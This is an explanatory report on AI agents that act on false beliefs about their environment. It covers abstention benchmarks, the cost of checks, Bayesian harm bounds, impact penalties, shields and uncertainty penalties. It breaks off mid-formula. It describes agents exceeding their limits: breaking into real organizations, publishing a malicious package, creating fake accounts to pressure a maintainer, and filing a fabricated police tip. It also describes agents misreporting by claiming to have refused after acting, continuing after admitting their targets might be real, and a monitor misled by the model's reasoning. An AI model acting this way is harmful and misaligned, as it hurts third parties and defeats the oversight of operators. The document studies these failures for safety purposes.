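Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested whether agents know when not to act. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair, while the other has a single change, such as a missing detail or a record that contradicts the request, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so it can't score well by always acting or always refusing.

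The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 did almost as well but made different mistakes. Gemini was right on 91% of the tasks where it should act and 65% of those where it should hold back, while Opus was right on 77% and 79%. On average, models were right on 81% of the tasks where they should act and 59% of the others. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back.

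The most worrying result for the threshold rule is that agents held back no more reliably on tasks that would change something than on tasks that only required a report. They were right about 59% of the time on the first kind and 62% on the second. Not every change is irreversible, but an agent that raised its threshold with the stakes should still have held back more reliably on the first kind.

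Some agents noticed the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it acted anyway and then claimed to have refused. When the warning sign appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it.

Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, found more sensitivity to the stakes when models judged a proposed action without carrying it out. Ten models saw pairs of scenarios meant to differ in only one respect, such as whether a file would be moved to the trash or permanently deleted. Depending on the model, making an action irreversible reduced how often the model chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, and raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. However, about half of these pairs also differed in some other way,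 so the size of these effects is uncertain.

All ten models were less careful when they had to do the task themselves, asking the user less often than when they only judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 4.2% of cases, down from 47.5%. Pochampally couldn't identify the cause because the two setups differed in several ways, including that agents doing the task had to think of the action themselves. But the drop may help explain why Liu and colleagues, who also had agents do the tasks, found no extra caution.

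The three models that Pochampally tested did much better with clear rules, making the right decision at least 97% of the time when a written policy settled whether to act or ask. An operator can therefore get much of the benefit of the threshold by writing "always ask before deleting a live database". That rule doesn't help if the agent is wrongly convinced that the database is a copy. "Always ask before deleting any database" would cover that case, but the agent would ask more often.

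A confidence threshold also works only if the agent follows its own judgment. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity suggested it knew these actions were wrong. Better calibration wouldn't prevent such actions. The Claude agents that mistook the internet for a simulation may not have acted on their stated beliefs either.

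### The cost of checking

If an agent can check a belief cheaply, it should usually do so even when it is sure enough to act. Suppose a check costs *c* and always gives the right answer. Acting at once risks an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*, so checking first is better if this is more than *c*, or

*p* < 1 − *c*/*L*

If a wrong action loses $100,000, a right one gains $100, and a check costs $10, the agent should act without checking only if it is more than 99.99% sure. If no check were available, being about 99.9% sure would be enough.

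Checks like this can be worthwhile and still seem pointless to the people who do them. If the agent in this example asks an engineer 10,000 times when it is 99.95% sure, the questions cost $100,000 and prevent about five mistakes, which would have cost $500,000. But the engineer finds that the agent was right the other 9,995 times. After a few hundred such questions, many engineers would approve the next one without looking or change the settings so that the agent stops asking, and either response raises *a*.

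Automatic checks take less effort but also raise false alarms. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that inspects an agent's commands before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. If 2% of an agent's commands were invalid, it would raise about five false alarms for every invalid command it caught. A simpler version caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. Neither version would necessarily catch a command to delete the wrong database, because such a command can be valid.

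A more skeptical review by a second copy of the model can also help. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to look for bugs instead of judging whether the repair was correct, overconfidence fell by up to 15 points. The cost per task rose from $0.23 to $0.52, which is trivial for a repair to important software but adds up when every small change is reviewed.

### A bound on the chance of harm

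A separate system could estimate how likely an agent's action is to cause harm and block it if the risk is too high, rather than trusting the agent's own confidence. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out how such a system could allow for errors in its own world model. The system would weight many possible theories of how the world works by how well each fits the evidence, then rely on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

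Suppose the system gives 98.5% weight to the theory that a database is a copy, and 1.5% to the theory that it is live. Deleting it has a 0.01% chance of causing harm under the first theory and a 99% chance under the second. Averaging over the theories gives a 1.5% chance of harm. The system would instead use 99% if it counted the second theory as plausible.

To decide this, the system ranks the theories from the highest weight to the lowest. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a share *α* of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. In the example, it keeps the theory that the database is live if *α* is 1.5% or less. The bound is then

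true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory the system keeps

Let *w* be the weight the system gave the true theory before it saw any evidence, and let *δ* be the chance of failure its operator will accept. If *α* is less than *δw*, the bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

The proof relies on a property of Bayes' rule, the standard way to update weights as evidence comes in. Misleading evidence can lower the true theory's weight, but the chance that this weight ever falls below *δ* times its starting value *w* is at most *δ*. As long as the weight stays above *δw*, it is also above *α*. Because combined weights never exceed 1, this is enough for the system to keep the true theory. The highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps is then at least the true chance.

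Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler version, which uses only the theory with the highest product of weight and chance of harm. It works once the system has seen enough evidence, but the theorem gives no figure for how much is enough. The theorem also requires independent observations from an unchanging source, which is unrealistic for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next.

Both versions assume that the list includes the true theory from the start. This is a strong assumption, because the most dangerous world-model errors may involve possibilities nobody thought to include. The system also needs a definition of harm and evidence about when harm occurs. If someone or something tampers with the records of harm, the evidence may favor a theory that predicts the false records over one that predicts the actual harm.

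The guarantee can also make the system extremely cautious. If the true theory starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000 and the operator accepts a 1% chance of failure, *α* must be below 1 in 100,000. A far-fetched theory with a weight just above that could block a harmless action.

Bengio and colleagues found this trade-off in a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which exploded if a payout was too high. There were 1,024 theories about how the payouts worked. With a very low *α*, the system blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With a high *α*, it blocked too few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a system that averaged over the theories. The acceptable risk per action also has to be low, because risks add up over many actions.

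Computation is the largest practical obstacle. There are 1,024 theories about the slot machine because it has ten hidden settings, each either on or off. A hundred such settings would give about 10³⁰ theories, far too many to list, and a company's computer systems have many more than a hundred. The system would have to weigh all these theories and then search for the pessimistic ones each time the agent proposed an action.

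Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the weights and find the pessimistic theories quickly. But the network would make errors of its own, which the guarantee doesn't cover. They also warn that the agent might learn to find actions that the network wrongly rates as safe.

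## Claude agents that took the internet for a simulation

During tests of their hacking skills in 2026, Claude agents broke into the systems of several organizations unrelated to the tests. Anthropic had told the agents that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The four known incidents are the best-documented case of several capable agents acting on the same false statement about their surroundings. Anthropic had full records of the runs, so its researchers could replay parts of them with different evidence to see whether the agents' behavior changed.

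Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes three of the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds the fourth and examines the causes. All the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a machine in a made-up scenario and find a piece of secret information, the flag. An outside firm, Irregular, built the test environments, and the agents ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic's public models have. Their instructions didn't say which systems were off limits. Neither company knew that the machines were online, so the people running the tests shared the agents' false belief.

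### What the four agents did

| Agent | What it took its targets to be | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered one security company's database |
| An internal research model | Other contestants' targets, in a sealed copy of the internet | Broke into one company's system, then stopped when it recognized the company as real |
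| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was taking part in the exercise | Downloaded user records and deleted a user's account |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | Took over a machine and read one person's private information |

Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated for almost the entire run. Early on, it noted that if the internet were real, publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". In the same passage of reasoning, it decided that the internet was probably simulated, and it never seriously reconsidered. It spent most of the run trying to register the accounts it needed, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number.

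The research model took more care. When its intended target shut down, it used about 50,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) to test whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a complete replica, so it attacked a neighboring system. Several hundred actions later, it recognized a real company's name and stopped.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew that the company it had found was real, but concluded that it had permission because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target and could be reached from the exercise. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task didn't work, so it looked elsewhere.

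The agents needed some hacking skill to do harm. An agent that can only write a report about a database could have held any of these beliefs harmlessly. But persistence seems to have mattered more than advanced skill. According to Anthropic, the first three agents used only basic techniques and found no complex vulnerabilities. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Mythos 5 published its package only after about 1,400 actions. An agent with the same mistaken belief that gave up after a hundred actions would not have published it.

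The damage could have been larger. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security companies, which routinely install new packages to inspect them. The public registry removed the package within an hour. But nobody stopped the agents while they were working. Anthropic began its search on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models, and didn't find the January incident involving Opus 4.6 until August. The two affected organizations Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

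Anthropic also reported how many runs it searched, which most incident records leave out. In July, it reviewed 141,006 runs in which an agent could have reached the internet and found six that ended in unauthorized access, or about 1 in 23,500. That search missed the run with Opus 4.6, but a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as severe. These figures don't show how often agents do harm when they are online but believe they aren't, because Anthropic hasn't said how many of the agents were in that position.

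### Whether a false belief was the cause

In July, Anthropic said the agents attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise. It called that belief arguably reasonable and the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. At the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it also suspected motivated reasoning and recklessness. In September it withdrew its original claim, saying it should not have relied solely on what Claude said it believed.

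Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly described only about 1% as signs of the real internet, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the rest.

The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. About 200 actions later, the figure was around 15%. It was close to zero by the time the model published the package, even though evidence that the systems were real had been accumulating.

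To test whether Mythos 5's stated belief drove its behavior, the researchers edited what the model had just seen and ran it again from that point. When they added signs that the internet was real just before it committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the internet was or might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

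So false belief partly explains the attack. Mythos 5 stopped when the facts were beyond doubt, which suggests that it wasn't indifferent to whether its victims were real. But it also kept going while saying that they might be. At one point it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, and when the researchers asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered the figure to 1% or 2%. Winning an exercise matters so little that even a 5% chance of attacking a real company should have stopped it, so proceeding was reckless even if its estimate was honest.

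The belief itself was partly excusable. Anthropic had told Mythos 5 that it was offline, test environments often contain realistic details, and many of its training tasks had used simulated websites. Suppose an agent starts out 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, and each sign of reality it sees is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the signs are independent, ten of them bring it to about even odds. An agent that counts only one sign in seventy, roughly the ratio between Mythos 5's two readings of the evidence, would need about 700. The signs weren't independent, because a good enough simulation would produce all of them, so an honest agent could also have stayed unsure for a long time, but that doesn't explain why Mythos 5 became more confident as it went on.

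Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity during the 234 actions where its reasoning explicitly referred to a simulation. In 19% of them, that activity included a sign that the model was representing its surroundings as real. The tool used to read this activity sometimes produces fabricated output, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

Opus 4.7's behavior depended on its belief about permission. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, since the model was already correct about that. It interacted with the company's site in 69% of unedited replays and 67% of those with the extra evidence. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was just reading. A direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. This looks much more like an ordinary world-model error, because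 correcting the belief changed the behavior. But Opus 4.7 questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays, yet it always conceded that nobody had authorized the attack when the researchers asked.

In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model had stopped. Replays from that moment suggest the stop was lucky, since the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further stretch of ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would have had a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred, but if it tended to make the same decision every time, it might never have stopped. When the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, it stopped every time.

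The research model's other replays are the best evidence that the task was shaping its beliefs. When it was shown unambiguous proof that a system was real, it left that system alone but always looked for another that might be simulated. It had no need to decide that the internet was fake when it was allowed to end a broken task without penalty, and it always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

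### Independent evidence

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, so the same configuration error can't have caused it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted harmful code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

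Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This is stronger evidence against a purely honest mistake than Anthropic's replays, in which the model usually admitted only that harm was possible. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less pronounced behavior in models from other companies.

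METR agreed in September to investigate the four Anthropic incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff, for an initial eight weeks. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published its findings. A separate METR paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's August report, so it does not independently check what the agents believed. The detailed analysis of the four incidents so far comes from Anthropic itself.

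### How newer models behaved in a replica

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only way to get the flag was to go outside the stated limits. Another AI system simulated the environment and tried to draw out bad behavior. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malware or breaking into a third party's system.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
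| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

Greater skill didn't always mean more harm. Mythos 5.1 equals or exceeds Mythos 5 in Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, but did severe harm less than half as often. Biased reasoning can't explain the whole pattern either. In a separate set of scenarios, Opus 4.6's reasoning was more biased than Mythos 5's, but it did severe harm in the replica only about a quarter as often. Mythos 5 was probably more willing or more able to act on its conclusions, but the replica results don't show which.

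All the severe harm came in runs where the model said that something about the situation was fake. Because the tests ran in a replica, the model was right, and its behavior there doesn't show that it would do the same harm in a real system. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these results to the real world. It also doesn't know how often agents in ordinary use encounter an impossible task with unclear limits. The percentages are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often any of them would do harm.

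XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. If the second explanation is right, the models could behave worse when they don't detect a test.

Anthropic has some evidence that rewarding a model for accepting that something can't be done reduces biased reasoning. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had a few such tasks early in training. It released the other, partly because staff found it much more usable, and now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. A later experimental version, trained on a wider set of these tasks, averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released version. The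 released version's training also penalized unnecessary questions to the user. People prefer an agent that gets on with the job, but some of the questions it no longer asks might have caught a false belief.

### When the task shapes the belief

These incidents suggest that the error rate *e* and the uncaught share *a* should be measured together, because some false beliefs are harder for a check to catch than others. An agent trying to finish a task may adopt a false belief because that belief permits the next step, then use the same belief to dismiss whatever should have corrected it.

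An agent's false belief that it is in a simulation can also mislead its overseer. Anthropic tested an AI monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 50% of actions when it couldn't see the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

Suppose a monitor misses 10% of an agent's ordinary slips, and 2% of the agent's decisions rest on a false belief. An operator would expect 0.2% of decisions to end in an uncaught error. But if the agent reasoned its way into half of those false beliefs, and the monitor accepts that reasoning 99% of the time, the monitor misses 54.5% of the errors overall. About 1.1% of decisions then end in an uncaught error, more than five times the operator's estimate.

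Confidence thresholds have the same weakness, because an agent that must be certain to continue may simply become certain. Testers can also underestimate *e* if they only set tasks that an agent can finish. In three of the four incidents, the agent turned to outside systems after failing to complete the exercise as intended. Anthropic admits that it had never tested a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

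One remedy is to give the agent limits that apply even if it is wrong about its environment. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". An agent told that it has no access may conclude that any internet it finds is fake, but the instruction not to use the internet applies whether or not access exists. Instructions can lose their effect after a few turns, though. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came last in the context, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it.

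### The false police tip

A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, caused a very different incident in the same month. On July 18, it submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about the murder and had a tip form. Haiku wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site contained no description.

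Haiku's beliefs are much less clear than those of the agents in the other cases. It had no sighting to report, so the tip was a fabrication, not an honest mistake about the murder. If there was a world-model error, it concerned what would happen when Haiku submitted the form. Haiku may have thought that the form was a harmless sample or that an example task had no consequences, or it may not have considered the question. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classes the case as submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have, which describes the action but not the belief behind it. The instructions also made the mistake easier. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that they prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting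 anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

Anthropic considers this case and the others disclosed with it significantly less severe than the break-ins. That fits the claim that the same sort of error does less damage in a less capable agent, but only loosely, because Haiku had a different task and different instructions. It also met no obstacles, so it made no long effort to get around any. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the police knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its logs 72 days later. Filling in a web form takes almost no skill, so Haiku's limited abilities would not have protected the investigation if the spam filter had let the tip through.

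## Impact measures and cautious planning

Several methods make an agent limit its own effects. An impact measure reduces the agent's reward when the agent changes its surroundings more than its task requires. Other methods cap the harm an agent expects to do, block actions that look unsafe, or make the agent plan for bad outcomes. These methods could lower *s* and *a* even if the error rate stayed the same. But most of them use the agent's world model to predict what an action will change, so a false belief can make them miss the harm they are meant to prevent.

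### Relative reachability

An agent told to cross a room quickly might break a vase on the way, while an agent told to make an omelette has to break eggs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use these examples to show why a ban on irreversible actions is too blunt, since it would prevent the omelette as well as saving the vase. They subtract a penalty instead, so the agent's total reward at each step is

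*r* − *βd*

Here *r* is the reward from the task, *d* measures how far the current state deviates from a baseline state, and *β* scales the penalty. Walking through the vase saves only a little time, so the penalty outweighs the gain. Making the omelette earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs.

Relative reachability defines *d* as the average loss of access to possible states:

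*d* = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*b*, *s*) − *R*(*x*, *s*), 0)

The sum covers every state *s* in the set *S* of possible states. The current state is *x*, and the baseline is *b*. *R*(*x*, *s*) is 1 if the agent is in state *s*, 0 if it can never get there from *x*, and between 0 and 1 if getting there takes many steps or might fail. For example, if a system has 1,000 possible states and deleting a database puts 400 of them permanently out of reach, *d* rises by up to 0.4.

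An older measure was based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline. Any irreversible action brought the maximum penalty, so an agent that had broken one vase received no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. Krakovna and colleagues compared this measure with relative reachability in a small grid where an agent had to push a box out of its way. With the older measure, the agent took the shortest route and wedged the box in a corner, but with relative reachability it pushed the box somewhere it could still be moved.

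The choice of baseline also matters:

| Baseline | Meaning | Problem in the experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent started | The agent took sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent saved a vase from falling off a belt, collected its reward, then put the vase back |
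| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped its latest action | Neither of these |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent also has to compare predicted futures. If it puts a vase on a conveyor belt, nothing has broken yet, so comparing only the present states would miss the damage.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalize changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect for goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

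*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ|*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

where *R* is the reward for its task. Random goals can work because damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. A broken machine, for instance, is useless for making any product. In some of the tests, five random goals were enough.

The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty for losses alone would let an agent disable its own off switch, because that makes the agent better able to pursue almost any goal.

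Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grids. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back in danger, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The full method avoided all five side effects, while an ordinary learning agent avoided only the last two. Relative reachability, with the inaction baseline and no penalty for gains, avoided three. Turner and colleagues expect it would have avoided all five with their baseline and a penalty for gains.

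The way the penalty is scaled can make it smaller for the same damage as an agent's reach grows. Suppose each auxiliary goal concerns one database and all are equally valuable. An agent in charge of a single database loses everything it could do by deleting it, so the penalty is *λ*. An agent in charge of ten loses only a tenth by deleting one, so the penalty is *λ*/10. Turner and colleagues also suggest scaling against the effect of some mild action, which can avoid this problem.

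These experiments provide little evidence about agents with false beliefs. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing, and Turner and colleagues gave their planning agents perfect models too. One version without a model avoided four of the five side effects, but it learned over 6,000 episodes, acting at random for the first 4,000. It was free to cause harm while it learned, which wouldn't be acceptable with a live database. Both papers mainly address flawed rewards, and an impact measure can make up for an omission in the reward only if the agent knows what its actions will do.

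Exact relative reachability is also impractical outside small grids, because it compares every pair of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a larger test and said that both measures needed more research before agents could use them in big, changing environments. In SafeLife, an agent moves through a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules, and it can easily destroy patterns unrelated to its task. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal, learned from random exploration. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

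| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without the penalty | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, with more fragile cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These agents had to learn their estimates, so the method can help even without a perfect model. But the results come from the environments where the agents trained. Side effects tended to increase when agents trained in more environments, though they stayed below those of the agent without a penalty. A simpler penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting state, usually left the agent with no reward in the last task, where cells change on their own.

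### An agent that mistakes a live database for a copy

The earlier database example can also show how an impact penalty works when an agent has a false belief. The agent can save $100 in storage fees by deleting a copy of a database, but it has mistaken the live database for the copy. Losing the live database would cost customers $1 million. This time, the agent's reward counts only storage fees, and the designer has scaled the impact penalty to equal the loss the agent expects to cause.

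| Agent's belief | Value of deleting without a penalty | Value of deleting with a penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain that it is a copy | $100 | $100 |
| 98% sure that it is a copy | $100 | −$19,900 |

An agent that is certain nobody will lose anything expects a penalty of about zero, so it deletes the database. An agent with a 2% doubt expects a penalty of 2% of the full loss, or $20,000, and leaves the database alone. The second agent's remaining doubt prevents the deletion, but the penalty is still necessary because without it the agent has no reason to protect the customers' data.

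Any doubt above 0.01% is enough to stop the agent here, as it was for the calibrated agent that counted the loss itself. If the loss were only $4,000, a 2% doubt would bring a penalty of $80, and the agent would go ahead. A larger *λ* could stop it, but no *λ* is large enough to stop an agent that has no doubt.

The penalty also depends on the agent's belief about the baseline. Suppose the agent knows the database is live but wrongly believes a scheduled job will erase it tonight. Deleting it now then appears to change almost nothing, so the penalty is again close to zero.

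### Impact penalties for language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to language models. The agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. Weaker models, called overseers, also score every action. The penalty *Δ* for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline, such as asking a person. The agent takes the action with the highest usefulness minus *λΔ*. After each action, the system adjusts the strength of the penalty:

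*λ* ← *λ* + *η*(*ℓ* − *α*)

Here *ℓ* is the observed harm, from 0 to 1, *α* is the average harm the operator will accept, and *η* sets the speed of adjustment. *λ* rises after harmful actions and falls slowly after harmless ones. If the baseline is harmless and the overseers give every other action a different score from the baseline's, the long-run average harm is at most *α*, whatever situations the agent meets.

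Overman and Bayati tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a text-based adventure game whose makers had labeled unethical actions. Each result averages ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Rate of avoidable violations | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the least harmful action | 0% | 35.0 |

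The loosest target removed about 40% of the violations with no visible loss of reward, but the strictest reduced the reward by about a quarter. Rewards varied enough between runs that small differences could be due to chance.

This system would do little to stop the agent from deleting the database. If the overseers also mistake the database for a copy, they may score deleting it the same as leaving it alone. *Δ* is then zero, and the long-run guarantee no longer applies. If they do notice a difference, *λ* may still be too low, because it rises only after harm has occurred. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes.

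*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on language-model agents that did favors for one another, some of which could harm an absent team. The penalty cut the share of these risky favors that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of requests that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. The paper also tested telling agents which errors their earlier changes had caused, and the results suggest that this helped them keep doing favors in safer ways. Unlike a penalty, this feedback corrects the agents' beliefs about the effects of their actions.

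### Capping expected harm

A constrained decision process keeps separate totals for reward and cost. The agent maximizes its expected reward, subject to

expected cost ≤ *k*

where *k* is a limit set by the designer. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe a common way to train such an agent. It maximizes reward minus *λ* times cost, and after each round of training *λ* rises if the cost was above the limit and falls if it was below. *λ* reacts late, however, so the agent can break the limit while *λ* is small and then become too cautious once it has grown. Their own method adds a further correction whenever the agent exceeds the limit, which brings the cost back down sooner.

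Suppose destroying customers' data counts as a harm of 1, and an agent's expected harm is capped at 0.01. An agent certain that the database is a copy expects no harm, so the cap permits the deletion. If it sees a 2% chance that the database is not a copy, the expected harm is 0.02, which exceeds the cap. But the agent could flip a coin and delete the database only on heads. That would lower the expected harm to 0.01, which the cap permits because it limits only the average. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) notes that the usual training methods all limit the average, although others limit the worst harm at any step or the probability of exceeding a limit.

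Training can correct a false belief if the designer measures the actual damage each action causes. The agent would learn not to delete databases that look like this one only after destroying a few, so the training has to take place in a simulation. The simulation must also contain live databases that look like copies, or the agent will never learn that they exist.

### Shields

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks or replaces any that would break a safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to generate shields automatically from formal rules and a simplified model of the environment. In every test, agents with a shield did at least as well as those without one, and they usually learned better. The main drawback is that someone must supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. If that model repeats the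 agent's mistake of listing the database as a copy, the shield will let the agent delete it.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a shield for language-model agents that depends on whether an action can be undone. Before the agent changes anything, the shield goes through four steps:

1. It reconstructs the current state from the database and the record of the agent's past actions, without using the agent's account of them.
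2. It searches a hand-written catalog of tools for a sequence of actions that would undo the proposed one.
3. It scores each step of that sequence from 0 to 1 for how fully it reverses the change, and takes the lowest score.
4. It blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.8.

They tested six models on simulated customer-service tasks, running each model 150 times in each setting. The table shows the average task score, from 0 to 1, for four of the models.

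| Model | Airline tasks, without shield | Airline, with shield | Retail tasks, without shield | Retail, with shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The shield helped weaker agents with airline bookings but made stronger agents worse, and it more than halved the stronger agents' scores on retail tasks. This may be because irreversible actions by weak agents are often mistakes, while those by strong agents are more often what the customer wanted. If this pattern holds more widely, blocking irreversible actions will prevent more useful work as agents improve, but six models are too few to establish that. Kang and colleagues also point out that task scores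 don't measure how much harm the shield prevented. A shield that blocks a lot of good work could still be worthwhile if it stops one deletion that would cost millions.

This shield handles the database better than the earlier methods because it doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. If the catalog lists no way to restore a deleted database, the shield blocks the deletion whether the agent's doubt is 2% or zero. However, it also blocks the deletion of real copies, and it would fail if the catalog entry were wrong. Labels from toolmakers can't safely replace a checked catalog. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol lets toolmakers mark a tool as destructive but treats the label as advisory.

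### Penalizing uncertainty

Pessimistic planning lowers the value of any action whose effects the agent can't predict well. It is most useful when an agent learns from a fixed set of past data, because it can't correct a wrong prediction by trying the action. Such an agent might otherwise exploit errors in its world model, as in the *Doom* experiment. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) replace the reward *r* with

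*r* − *λu*

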